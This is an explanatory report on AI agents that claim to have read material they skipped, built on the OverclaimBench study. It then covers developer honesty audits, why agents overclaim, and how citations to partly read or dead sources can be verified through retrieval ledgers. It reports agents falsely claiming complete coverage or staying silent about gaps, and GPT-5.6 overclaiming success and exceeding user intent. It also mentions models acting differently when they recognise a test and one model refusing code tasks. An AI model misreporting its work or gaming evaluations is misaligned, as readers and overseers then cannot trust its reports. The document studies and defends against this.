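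| Planning brief from a software team's backlog | 519 | 133,374 | 3 |

Eight commercial models ran in their makers' harnesses, and four open-weight models ran in Claude Code. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three code tasks, leaving 1,140 runs. The prompts didn't pressure the agents to hide anything. They also asked each agent to report how it had scoped its review, so an agent that skipped files could disclose this just by answering the question.

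Smyth and colleagues counted a file as *touched* if the agent's tool results contained at least one line that appeared in no other file. A filename didn't count, but a single matching line from a search did, as did anything read by a subagent (a second agent that does part of the main agent's work). Under this lenient test, an agent that saw only the 2,000-character preview would have touched R7, so its claim to have read the whole report would not count as an overclaim.

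For runs that missed at least one file, Claude Opus 4.8 compared the final report with the list of missed files. It sorted the reports into those that explicitly claimed complete coverage, those that did not mention the gap, and those that admitted it.

### What the agents read and reported

Agents left at least one file entirely unread in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). They falsely claimed complete coverage in 409 of the reports on those runs, didn't mention the gap in 213, and disclosed it in 152. Smyth and colleagues call the first two groups, 80.4% of these reports, *misleading*.

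| Model | Runs that missed a file | False claim, among those runs | Silence, among those runs | Misleading in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59.0% | 0.0% | 59.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 51.7% | 13.3% | 65.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60% | 58.3% | 8.3% | 66.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 73.6% | 1.9% | 75.5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 9.8% | 65.9% | 75.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57% | 73.7% | 8.8% | 82.5% |
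| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 64.0% | 18.7% | 82.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 55.0% | 30.0% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67% | 62.7% | 22.4% | 85.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82% | 34.1% | 56.1% | 90.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 57.6% | 37.3% | 94.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78% | 56.4% | 39.7% | 96.2% |

The models' summaries misled readers in different ways. Claude Opus 5's summaries always included a statement about coverage, and in 59% of its incomplete runs that statement was false. Grok-4.6's summaries seldom made a false claim about coverage but usually didn't mention it. Counting only false statements would rank Grok-4.6 as by far the most honest of the twelve models, although its summaries disclosed the gap in only a quarter of its incomplete runs.

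A stricter definition of reading would make the results worse. Agents received every measurable line in only 19.3% of runs. Even among runs where agents accessed every file, they received less than half of the lines in 17.8%.

These rates shouldn't be applied directly to a summary of fourteen council reports. Smyth and colleagues built the tasks to demand thorough reading, partly because simpler collections didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They refined the tasks mainly against Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models. The finding that agents often misreport a gap when one exists carries over best, because it held for every model tested.

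### There was room for all the files

Smyth and colleagues chose collections small enough to fit in every commercial model's context window, so lack of room can't explain the unread files. The proofs took up 76% of the smallest window, Grok-4.6's 500,000 tokens, and no other task needed more than 27%.

Individual tool results can be truncated whatever the size of the context window. An agent that prints a hundred files with one command may receive only the beginning of the output, and the later files would count as untouched. Truncation may have caused some of the gaps, but the agents could still have opened the missing files one at a time, or said which files they hadn't seen.

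So raising a harness's limits can help a model read more of a truncated source, but it won't reliably make the model's report accurate. Truncation may even make honest reporting harder. When an agent skips a file, its record has no call that opened the file. The record for R7 does contain a successful call, and only the truncation notice shows that 96% of the report is missing. OverclaimBench doesn't test this case because its scoring ignores gaps within a file.

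### Defects behind a clean report

A false claim of coverage can hide defects like the planted ones, which included a fraud alarm whose response had been switched off and a backup job that reported success while failing.

| What happened in the run | Share of planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| The agent touched every file | 32.4% |
| It missed a file and did not mention it | 42.0% |
| It missed a file and claimed complete coverage | 58.2% |
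| It missed a file and admitted it | 76.8% |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of those that touched every file. The mix of tasks differs between the rows, so the tasks may account for part of the difference. The high figure for agents that admitted a gap is partly due to the proof review, where admissions were more common and defects were harder to spot. Admitting a gap doesn't make the review better, but it lets the reader know to look further.

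Agents reported 83.2% of the defects when all the necessary lines had entered the context, and 1.8% when any were missing. For the flood summary, the necessary lines are the paragraph containing the council's decision. The officer can't tell from a confident claim to have reviewed the report whether that paragraph was delivered.

### Handing the reading to subagents

Smyth and colleagues also ran six Claude and GPT models on the same tasks with one instruction changed. Half of the 1,200 runs had to use subagents, and half were not allowed to. The last row below is calculated from the two above it.

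| | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Average share of lines read | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Runs that missed a file | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
| Misleading reports among those runs | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading reports among all runs | 46.0% | 30.5% |

Smyth and colleagues conclude that subagents increase coverage but do not improve honesty. That is right for the runs that stayed incomplete. A reader who doesn't know whether the review was complete would still be better off with subagents, because the chance of a misleading report falls from 46% to about 31%.

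The increase among incomplete runs came entirely from summaries that didn't mention the unread material, which rose from 20.2% to 43.5%, while false claims fell from 60.5% to 50.3%. The main agent may not have known which files its subagents skipped. The set of incomplete runs also differed with and without subagents. Claude Opus 5 had only six incomplete runs with subagents, compared with 28 without, and those six may have been unusually difficult.

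Within both model families, stronger models were about as likely as weaker ones to mislead after missing a file.

### What developers measure

Anthropic scores several of these failures separately. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, one model released with two levels of safeguards, describes an audit of about 4,100 simulated sessions. One model probes the model under test, and another scores its behaviour. The scores relevant to summaries cover:

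- *false completion claims*, where the model says that a task is complete, successful or verified when it isn't;
- *input hallucination*, where it misrepresents a file, a tool result or something the user wrote;
- *important omissions*, where it leaves out facts that the user would clearly find important;
- *failure to disclose bad or lazy behavior*, where the omission concerns its own earlier use of tools.

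Mythos 5.1 did better than earlier models on false completion claims and input hallucination. Its scores on the two kinds of omission were broadly similar to those of other recent models. If the same is true in ordinary use, newer models make fewer false statements about their work but are about as likely to fail to mention a gap. Anthropic notes that the audit has limited coverage of very long tasks and of models working with other agents, the conditions in which OverclaimBench found problems.

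Anthropic also searched its training records for final reports that contradicted what the model had done. On a shared set of tasks, an automatic classifier flagged 0.59% of episodes for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1. It flagged 0.20% of episodes across Claude Fable 5's whole training mix, but that model overclaimed in 39% of its OverclaimBench runs. The 0.20% and 39% figures can both be right because Anthropic built the classifier to flag only clear-cut cases, and the rate covers every sampled training episode, many of which may have given the model nothing to hide. OverclaimBench uses long, tedious reviews and checks every file.

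A third test comes closer to summarising. Anthropic gives a model the record of a finished coding task, containing failures that a user would probably miss, and asks for a summary. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, that model failed to disclose them 3.7% of the time. In a commentary on Anthropic's June card, Digital Applied (2026) says that 4.6% of Claude Fable 5's summaries were dishonest, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. This is a large improvement, but the model in this test has the whole record, so it doesn't have to notice that it skipped something itself.

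Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours found in coding work. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* quotes OpenAI as saying that rates of misaligned behaviour had risen but remained low in absolute terms. The highest rate in OpenAI's chart was about a quarter of a percent of coding tasks taken from its employees' work. But the GPT-5.6 models misled readers in 93.6% of their incomplete OverclaimBench runs, so a low average across ordinary tasks is little reassurance about a long document review.

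Another weakness of tests run by developers is that models may behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) examined Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal state linked awareness of being tested to a choice the model made, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. In Claude's constitution, its statement of how its models should behave, Anthropic asks them to act consistently whether or not they think someone is testing them. But cheema points out that the card gives little indication of how far, or in which direction, test awareness changes behaviour, so nobody can correct the honesty scores for this effect.

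*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 card, says the company's standard for honesty also covers false impressions created by framing or omission, and treats answers full of hedges as a fault. By that standard, a summary that cites R7 after a 4% preview can be dishonest even if it never claims a full reading.

In a biology exercise with expert teams, Anthropic found that the newest model, Mythos 5.2, sometimes cited literature with "only shallow contextual relevance", according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. A model can produce this kind of citation after reading only a title or abstract on the right topic.

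### Why agents overclaim

Training may reward reports that look successful. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader sees only the final report, a false claim to have reviewed 100 files can score as well as a true one and takes far less work. An accurate report that the model read only 40 of the 100 files might score lower than either.

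The best evidence for this comes from an earlier model, OpenAI's o3, which made false claims about its own actions. OpenAI attributed these claims to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. In response, it trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. OverclaimBench results for the later GPT-5.6 models suggest that this training didn't carry over to long reviews. That isn't very surprising, because admitting to skipping part of a feasible task means reporting poor work, unlike admitting that a task is impossible.

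Smyth and colleagues also suggest a version in which the graders did nothing wrong, though they tested neither version. If training tasks were easy enough that models always did the work they reported, training would never have distinguished doing the work from saying it was done. Models would report work they hadn't done only later, on tasks long enough that they might stop early.

Agents may also overclaim because they lose track of what they have read, though this doesn't seem to be the main cause. If it were, overclaiming should be most common among agents that missed only a few files, since it is easier to forget three files than ninety. Yet agents that read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that read nearly all of it. Losing track is a better explanation when subagents do the reading or when the harness has cleared earlier results from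 the context.

Writing conventions probably contribute too. Reviewers conventionally write that they checked everything, and a model may copy this. In a separate check, Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single proof with a faulty step and asked whether it was ready for sign-off. In some of its reports, the model approved the proof, restated the faulty step in its correct form and wrote that every step was justified, although the faulty step was the only one without a justification. The model had only one file to read, so it had no skipped work to conceal. It seems to have described the proof it expected, though Smyth and colleagues present this as an interpretation. In the same way, a summariser that expects councils to approve their officers' proposals could report R7's £6 million as an approved budget.

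A developer can partly separate these causes by giving the agent, just before it writes its report, an accurate list of the files it opened. If false claims then become rare, the agent had mostly lost track of what it had opened. If they continue, the cause is more likely training or habit, and the harness should write the statement of coverage itself.

### Disclosing a partial reading

When the missing text is available and affordable, as the rest of R7 is, the model should read it.

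If the model can't read more, a narrower claim such as "R7 opens with a proposal to spend £6 million" is often enough. The model should add a caveat when the reader would probably still draw the wrong conclusion. The officer asked about the budget and may take the proposal as the answer, so the summary should add that the unread part of R7 may record a decision.

The most useful caveats name the missing material and say how it could change the answer:

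| Caveat | What the officer can do with it |
|---|---|
| "This summary may be incomplete." | Nothing in particular |
| "R7 was truncated." | Guess that something is missing |
| "This summary uses only the first 4% of R7." | Judge how large the gap is |
| "The £6 million is a proposal from the opening of R7. Later sections may record a decision." | Open R7 and look for the decision |

The harness can report the amounts better than the model can, because it has a record of what it delivered. It could add a line such as "14 reports found: 1 opened in part, 2 seen as short extracts, 11 not seen." The model would then only need to identify which of its conclusions depend on the missing text.

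The main objection to disclosure is that constant caveats make the important ones hard to notice. Suppose a summary has 20 citations, all to partly read sources, and the unread text would change only two of the sentences. Twenty identical warnings would be accurate but wouldn't help the reader find those two. Similarly, in the reservation experiment by Zhao and colleagues, a vague note made the newest models cautious whether or not a record was missing. Human readers may learn to skip a warning that appears every time.

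Asking the model to warn only about important gaps doesn't fully solve this, because it can't know what is important in text it hasn't read. For example, the opening of R7 gives no sign that the council later approved a different amount. A safer rule depends on the kind of sentence the model is writing, as does the choice between a snippet and an opened page. If a single unread passage could prove the sentence wrong, the model should read further or add a specific caveat. In less clear cases, a sensible test is whether the user would clearly find the missing fact important, which is how Anthropic defines an important omission.

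Under this rule, the officer's summary might read: "R7 opens with a proposal to spend £6 million on flood defences. Later sections may record the council's decision, so I'd check them before using this figure." The coverage line from the harness would come at the end, where it wouldn't interrupt the answer.

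## Source identifiers that lead back to the full text

If a summary includes advice to check the later sections of R7, the officer needs a citation that leads to them. The report may have several identifiers in the harness and its tools, such as a web address, a place in a list of search results and a path to a temporary file. Some work only inside the session, while others work for anyone but may lead to text that has changed since the model read it.

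### Who can open each identifier

| Identifier | Who issues it | Who can open it | How long it lasts | Can the text behind it change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web address | The site's owner | Anyone, unless the page needs a login | Until the owner moves or deletes the page | Yes, without notice |
| DOI | The publisher, through a registration agency | Anyone, though the full text may need a subscription | Indefinitely, if the publisher keeps it up to date | Yes, through corrections |
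| Database record number | The database | Anyone with access to the database | As long as the database keeps the record | Often |
| Search-result number | The search tool | Software that holds that list of results | Usually one conversation | Yes, a new search can give the number to another page |
| Document index in an API | The API, from the order of the documents | Anyone who has the original request | One request | Yes, the next request can have a different order |
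| Artifact path | The harness | Programs with access to the same storage | Often one session | Yes, if another file overwrites it |
| Artifact identifier with a hash | The harness | Anyone the harness allows | Until the harness deletes the artifact | Yes, but the hash reveals the change |

A path such as `/tmp/session-41/call-3.txt` refers to a file on the machine that ran the agent, so the officer cannot use it to open the file on a different computer. An outside reader can use an artifact identifier only if the harness gives that reader access and keeps the file long enough.

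A DOI (digital object identifier) is a lasting name used mostly for academic papers. The publisher registers it with the paper's current web address and updates the address if the paper moves. A DOI generally identifies the paper rather than a particular version of it, so the publisher can correct the text without changing the DOI.

Numbers that depend on the order of results need more care because they can change between runs. OpenAI's guide to formatting citations recommends identifiers such as `turn0file0`, which means the first file from the first tool call, but also says that a source should keep the same identifier across runs. The number after "turn" rises with each tool call, so if the model looks up the weather before it searches for flood reports, R7 becomes `turn1file0`.

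That does no harm if software replaces the identifier before a reader sees it. OpenAI recommends having the model write the identifier and the application turn it into a link. This also prevents invented addresses, because the model never writes one. The model could still make up an identifier, but the application would find no matching source and could reject the citation.

### Keeping a copy of what the model saw

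A working web address may no longer show the text the model used. If the council replaces R7 with a revised report that leaves out the original proposal, an officer who follows the link will find no mention of £6 million and may think the model made the figure up.

The model may not have seen the live page. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* describes a cache that can return an out-of-date version of a page, so the retrieval time the tool records doesn't establish which version the model received. According to Anthropic, developers can bypass the cache in newer versions of the tool.

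Some pages change constantly. Google Cloud's *Grounding with Google Search* includes an example in which a model answers a question about the weekend's weather in Chicago and cites a Google search for the weather there. A week later, the same link would show a different forecast.

The remedy is to cite the public address together with a dated, hashed snapshot. The harness can do this as soon as it retrieves a page:

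1. It stores the full text it received, with the time and a hash.
2. It asks a public web archive, such as the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, to save the page.
3. It compares the archived text with its own copy, in case the site gave the archive a different version.
4. It puts the public address, the archived address, the date and the hash in the citation record.

The public address shows who published the report and leads to any later corrections. The archived copy shows an outside reader what the report said at the time. The hash applies to the harness's own copy and may not match the archived page, because archives often add a banner and rewrite links.

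A public archive can't save a confidential report or a page behind a login. The organisation that runs the agent has to keep its own copy of these for as long as people may rely on the summary. That is usually much longer than the default lifetime of an artifact.

### Pointing to the passage

If a citation links only to the top of R7, the officer still has a long report to read. It can instead point to a specific passage in several ways.

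A *character range* is the most precise identifier, but it applies only to one version of the text. If another program extracts the same web page with different spacing, every position after the first difference shifts. A range is useful for software that has the stored copy, but a human reader can't easily find character 31,500 by counting.

The range also has to give positions in the whole report. Suppose the harness gives the model characters 26,000 to 34,000 of R7 as a separate document. The council's decision then starts at position 5,500 of that document, and the harness has to add 26,000 to get its position in R7. Otherwise, the citation will point to a different passage in R7.

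*Page numbers* are easier for people to use but less exact. They can also be off by a few pages if the software counts the cover and the printed numbers don't. The page ranges in Anthropic's *Citations* also need converting because the end page is exclusive. A range from 5 to 6 means page 5 alone, so an application that displays "pages 5–6" sends the reader to an extra page.

A reader can search for *quoted text* even if the publisher changes the layout. The quotation has to be long enough to appear only once, since "£3.5 million" might occur ten times in a budget report.

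A *text fragment* puts the quotation into the web address. The link ends in `#:~:text=` followed by the quoted words, with codes in place of spaces and some other characters. A browser that supports text fragments opens the page, scrolls to the first match and highlights it. If it finds no match, it usually opens the top of the page without an error message, so the citation should also include the quotation for the reader to search for.

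### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google return

The three companies' citation features attach sources to parts of an answer, but they differ in how much they return about the passage.

| Feature | How it identifies the source | How it identifies the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, supplied documents | Document index and title | Characters, pages or blocks, with quoted text |
| Anthropic, web search | Address and title | Up to 150 characters of quoted text |
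| OpenAI, web search | Address and title | None |
| OpenAI, files | File identifier and name | None |
| Google, web search | Address, often a redirect, and the publisher's domain | Quoted text in some responses |

Anthropic's citation feature for supplied documents splits plain text and PDFs into sentences. The model marks the sentences it is citing, and software copies them from the document and adds their location, so the model can't misquote them. In Anthropic's example, the document reads "The grass is green. The sky is blue." When the model answers that the grass is green, the citation gives the first sentence and its location, characters 0 to 20 of document 0.

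The document index starts at zero and follows the order of the documents in the request. If R7 is the third document, its index is 2, but that changes to 1 in the next request if the harness clears the first document. Anyone who stores the index therefore has to store the request too.

An earlier version of Anthropic's page guaranteed that citations would contain valid pointers to the supplied documents. The current page describes the same method but omits the guarantee. Anthropic also does not promise a citation for every claim. It tells developers who extract particular values to check that each one has a citation, and warns that a request for JSON alone may produce few or no citations.

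Developers can also supply their own search results. According to Anthropic's *Search results*, each citation then includes the source and title that the developer provided. If a harness gives a temporary path as the source, that path will appear in the citation.

Hosted web search returns less about the passage. Anthropic's *Web search tool* limits the quotation to 150 characters, and its example quotation stops mid-word. The result's text is encrypted, so a developer can't read or hash what the model received and has to fetch the page separately to make a snapshot.

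OpenAI's web search returns a start and end position with each citation. These positions mark where the link belongs in the model's answer, so they can't be used to find the passage on the source page. The same is true of the position in a file citation, as OpenAI's reference documentation shows. Developers who want to cite passages can use the format in OpenAI's guide, which allows line ranges such as L8–L13, though OpenAI recommends citing blocks of text in most systems because line ranges are harder for the model to get right.

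Google's character positions also refer to the answer. In the weather example, characters 85 to 214 of the answer give the temperatures and are linked to the first source in a list. Google Cloud's *Generate grounded answers with RAG* says that a response sometimes includes text quoted word for word from the source. For documents in a company's own data store, the response may include a page number.

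For web sources, Google returns an address that redirects to the publisher and works for up to 30 days. In an example from Google, the sources are titled only "aljazeera.com" and "uefa.com", so once the redirects expire, a reader would know which site the model cited but not which article. A developer who needs a lasting citation has to record the publisher's own address before the redirect expires.

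### Citations to a truncated source

None of these citation formats has a field for marking a source as truncated. If the harness gives Anthropic's API only the first 2,000 characters of R7, the model can cite the sentence containing the £6 million proposal, with the correct character range and an exact quotation. The citation will look the same as if the model had received the whole report.

The tools that fetch the text don't reliably show how much of a source the model received. Anthropic's fetch tool cuts pages that exceed a limit set by the developer. The documented result includes the address, content and retrieval time, but no truncation flag or original length. OpenAI's search limits how much text it returns by default, but developers can remove the limit for long research tasks. Its full list of sources gives the addresses the model consulted, but not how much of each page the model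 received.

Truncation can remove everything useful. In *Key Findings for Claude's Web Fetch Tool, Claude-interpreted*, rhyannonjoy describes fetching a tutorial with a limit of 5,000 tokens. The text ended partway through a link in the navigation menu, before the tutorial began. This was one person's test, and it relied on Claude's account of what it had received. But a citation to that page would have led readers to the full tutorial, when the model had seen only the menu.

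The harness therefore has to add the missing information itself, by storing each citation with the range of text it delivered. If it uses a hosted search tool and can't find out the range, it should record the range as unknown.

### Dead and invented addresses

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, used a web archive to distinguish citations to pages that no longer exist from citations to pages that never existed.

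Their software requested each address. They counted an address as not resolving if the server didn't answer or returned any error other than 403, which often means that a site blocks automated visitors. They then looked for each of these addresses in the Wayback Machine. They classified the page as dead if the archive had a copy from any date, and the address as invented if it had none.

They applied this to reports that another team had collected from ten products, in answer to 100 research questions:

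| Product | Addresses | Did not resolve | Classified as invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 5.4% | 4.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% |
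| Four OpenAI models with search | 296–402 each | 5.4–8.8% | 5.4–8.8% |

Across the ten products, 3 to 13% of cited URLs were classified as invented and 5 to 18% did not resolve. The average report from Gemini's research agent cited 113 URLs, about 15 of which had no record of ever existing.

Rao and colleagues conclude that research agents, which search and read in many steps, invent addresses more often than models that do a single search (pooled rates of 10.7% and 4.8%). But the study included only two agents. Gemini's supplied 73% of the agents' addresses, and OpenAI's had a lower rate than six of the eight search models, so the gap may reflect Gemini's agent more than research agents in general. The comparison within Gemini 2.5 Pro is more informative. Its rate was 13.3% in research mode and 4.8% with ordinary search.

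In a second test, the researchers collected 168,021 addresses from Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, of which 8.2% did not resolve. Claude's failure rate ranged from 4.0% on mathematics questions to 17.4% on healthcare. They took these addresses from the search records in the companies' APIs, not from the written answers. The failures therefore probably come mostly from outdated search results rather than addresses the models made up.

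All these models date from 2024 and 2025, and their makers have since replaced them, so the rates may not hold for current products.

### Whether the invented rate is a lower bound

Rao and colleagues call their rate of invented pages a conservative lower bound. But gaps in the archive inflate that rate, because a real page that the archive never saved looks invented once it disappears from the web.

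Let *I* be the number of invented addresses and *D* the number of dead ones. Let *c* be the share of dead pages that the archive saved, and *f* the share of invented addresses for which it happens to hold a copy, such as a saved error page. Then:

number classified as invented = *I*(1 − *f*) + *D*(1 − *c*)

Suppose 100 addresses fail, of which 40 are invented and 60 are dead. If the archive saved 80% of the dead pages and has no copy of any invented address, the method classifies 40 + 12 = 52 addresses as invented, which is 12 too many. The result would be a lower bound only if the archive held copies for at least 12 of the 40 invented addresses, which seems unlikely because there was no page there to save.

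The researchers give missing copies as one reason for calling their count of invented addresses a lower bound, yet they acknowledge in a footnote that missing copies inflate the count. Their other reasons are also weak. They excluded 403 errors, but 99.7% of the pages they sampled with that error were working or merely blocked when opened in a real browser, so the exclusion hid very few failures. The main method counted connection errors as failures, and about half of the sampled addresses with those errors were not dead.

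Small changes to an address could have a similar effect. If a search service adds a tracking code to a link and the page later disappears, the archive may hold only the plain address, so the full link could look invented. An expired redirect, such as the ones Google creates, would probably look invented too. It is safer to treat the 3 to 13% as an estimate that could be wrong in either direction and is quite possibly too high.

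### Letting models check their addresses

Rao and colleagues also built urlhealth, a tool that lets a model check its addresses before it answers. The tool classifies each address as live, dead with an archived copy, probably invented, or unknown. They tested it with three models on 435 questions and report that the share of addresses that did not resolve fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

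Their table of detailed results doesn't quite match these figures. For GPT-5.1, it lists 0.6% of addresses as dead and another 1.8% as probably invented, 2.4% in total. The table may include addresses that the model proposed and then dropped, but they don't explain the difference. The tool also couldn't classify 10 to 20% of addresses, mostly because sites blocked it. In a browser check of 600 such addresses from the earlier test, 11% were dead.

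A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, called the tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had flagged, and 7.5% of the addresses in its final answers still failed. A harness can avoid this by removing failed addresses itself.

Replacing a dead link is sometimes better than removing it. If the model read a page that has since gone offline, the citation should link to the archived copy. A model that instead links to any live page on the same subject improves its score but may cite a source it didn't use.

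A working link can also lead to the wrong source. Rao and colleagues mention an early study by Alkaissi and McFarlane in which ChatGPT gave five references with made-up titles and the PubMed IDs of unrelated papers. Checking only whether an ID opens a page would miss this, so the checker should also compare the title.

### A citation to character 31,500

Suppose the model has now read the part of R7 that contains the decision, and writes that the council approved £3.5 million. The harness could store this record, in which the addresses are invented:

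```json
{
  "claim": "The council approved £3.5 million for flood defences.",
  "source_id": "R7",
  "public_address": "council.example/reports/r7",
  "passage_link": "council.example/reports/r7#:~:text=approved%20a%20budget%20of%20%C2%A33.5%20million",
  "archived_copy": "archive.example/20261205093100/council.example/reports/r7",
  "retrieved_at": "2026-12-05T09:30:00Z",
  "content_hash": "sha256:4be1...09d7",
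  "hashed_text": "full extracted text of R7, UTF-8",
  "range": {"start": 31500, "end": 31546, "unit": "characters"},
  "quote": "The council approved a budget of £3.5 million."
}
```

The officer doesn't need to see most of this. The summary could show: "Flood defence report R7, Decision section: 'The council approved a budget of £3.5 million.' Read on 5 December 2026." The title would link to the passage, and the date would link to the archived copy.

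When the officer clicks the title, the browser should scroll to the decision and highlight it. If it doesn't, the officer can search the page for the quotation. If the sentence is no longer there, the archived copy shows what the report said in December. An auditor with access to the harness's stored text can recompute the hash, then compare characters 31,500 to 31,546 with the quotation.

The harness should fill in the range and quotation only from text it delivered to the model. A model that received only the preview could then cite the proposal but not the decision.

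## Checking that cited material was retrieved and shown to the model

A harness that records what it delivers to the model can check each citation before the officer sees the summary. The basic check needs no model, because software can look up the source, compare hashes, search for the quotation and compare character positions. Several systems published in 2026 do part of this, but some confirm only that a tool returned the source.

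### What the ledger records

A *retrieval ledger* is the harness's own record of what its tools returned and which parts it delivered to the model. After the preview of R7, the entry might look like this:

```json
{
  "artifact_id": "res_7c1e...e26f",
  "source_id": "R7",
  "addresses": ["council.example/reports/r7"],
  "content_hash": "sha256:4be1...09d7",
  "retrieved_at": "2026-12-05T09:30:00Z",
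  "size_chars": 48000,
  "delivered": [
    {"start": 0, "end": 2000, "agent": "main", "requests": [4, 5, 6]}
  ]
}
```

The numbers under `requests` identify the requests to the model that contained those characters. The harness should fill in the delivered ranges from each finished request, just before sending it. If it fills them in when the tool returns, it will miss later cuts, such as the one in Strands that can reduce R7 to 400 characters.

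The ledger also needs entries for documents that a developer puts in the prompt before the run starts. Flynt (2026), whose *GroundEval* system scores agents from their tool logs, notes that such text doesn't appear in a log of tool calls. A correct citation to one of these documents would look invented if the ledger had no entry for it.

*Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, describes similar logs that record the documents retrieved, the content from each that the platform passed to the model, and the citations the model produced. The survey notes that these logs are not tamper-evident, so someone with access could alter them unnoticed.

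### Three citations

The check fits in a few lines of pseudocode:

```
check(citation, ledger):
    entry = ledger entry for citation.source_id
    if there is no entry:                    return "not retrieved"

    text = stored copy of entry.artifact_id
    if text is missing:                      return "copy missing"
    if sha256(text) != entry.content_hash:   return "copy changed"

    if citation has a quotation:
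        places = ranges where it occurs in text
                 (only at citation.range, if given)
        if places is empty:                  return "quotation not found"
    else if citation has a range:
        places = [citation.range]
    else:                                    return "passage unknown"

    shown = merge(entry.delivered)
    if no place lies wholly inside shown:    return "not delivered"
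    return "pass"
```

The merging step joins ranges that touch, because a sentence can span two of them. If the model reads characters 2,000 to 10,000 and then 10,000 to 18,000, a sentence running from 9,990 to 10,040 is split between the two ranges.

Suppose a summary contains three citations. The first quotes the proposal in the preview of R7. The second quotes the council's decision, which the harness never delivered to the model. The model guessed the amount in the decision, and a program that adds citations to finished drafts found a matching sentence in the stored copy. The third cites R12, a report the model never opened.

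| Citation | In the ledger? | Hash matches? | Quotation found? | Delivered? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R7: "a proposed budget of £6 million" | Yes | Yes | At 1,200 to 1,231 | Yes | Pass |
| R7: "The council approved a budget of £3.5 million." | Yes | Yes | At 31,500 to 31,546 | No | Not delivered |
| R12: "The harbour wall is sound." | No | – | – | – | Not retrieved |

Only the last check catches the second citation. A record that the tool returned 48,000 characters shows that the harness received the decision, but not that the model saw more than the first 2,000.

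*Wayfinder* (2026), a system that learns from agents' citations which resources to search, uses a check that works on whole documents. It keeps this set:

*C* = { *d* : id(*d*) ∈ *I* and *d* ∈ ⋃ₖ *Dₖ* }

*I* is the set of identifiers the agent cited, and *Dₖ* is the set of documents its *k*-th tool call returned. This rule would discard R12 but keep both citations to R7. It is precise enough for learning where to search, but not for checking a sentence. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) describes a similar first layer, which checks that the cited document number exists and that the document is on the right topic.

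*Available* can be an even looser term. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how to trace agents' evidence, counts a document as available if a step produced or used it, or if it existed before the run and entered the record from outside. By that definition, all of R7 would count as available even if the model was shown only a 2,000-character preview.

### Quotations and paraphrases

An exact search rejects some honest quotations, for instance because the model replaced a line break with a space. *GRACE* (2026), a set of questions about Canadian law, sorts quotations into six tiers instead:

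| Tier | How the quotation matches the source |
|---|---|
| Exact | Every byte is the same |
| Normalised | The same, ignoring spacing and Markdown emphasis |
| Cleaned | The same, also ignoring details such as quotation marks, section notes and final punctuation |
| Assembled | Every fragment occurs word for word, but not side by side |
| Partial | At least half of the fragments occur |
| Unsupported | None of the above |

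The developers added the assembled tier because their model, Nemotron, often joined the opening words of a legal provision to the subparagraph that applied and left out the text between them. A simple search would have treated these valid quotations as made up. *GRACE* removes questions with citations in the bottom two tiers.

The assembled tier is riskier for a budget report. R7 contains both "The council approved a budget of" and "£6 million", so a false quotation joining the two would pass. A harness could accept assembled quotations only if the summary marks each omission, and the harness should also check that it delivered every fragment to the model.

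A paraphrase contains no quotation to search for, so the harness can ask the model to supply a character range or a short supporting quotation with every citation, even if the reader never sees it. If the model names only the source, the check should report "passage unknown". Software can still look for a matching passage afterwards, but it should search only the text delivered to the model, or it will repeat the mistake in the second citation above.

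### Redirects and duplicate copies

A citation may use a different address from the one in the ledger because the website redirected the request. The harness should store the requested address, every redirect and the final address as names for one artifact. It can also strip tracking codes, but it shouldn't drop everything after the question mark, because `reports?id=7` and `reports?id=12` may be different reports.

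When Hirsch and colleagues traced errors in research systems, they discarded citations to any address that the run's log did not show as retrieved. They also took the page text from the log instead of downloading it again, which avoided problems with paywalls and pages that change.

*LongSearchEval* (2026), a test of long web searches, also reuses saved text. If a saved page is faulty, the software tries to download it again. It records timeouts and blocked requests separately from addresses the model made up, so network faults don't count as fabrications.

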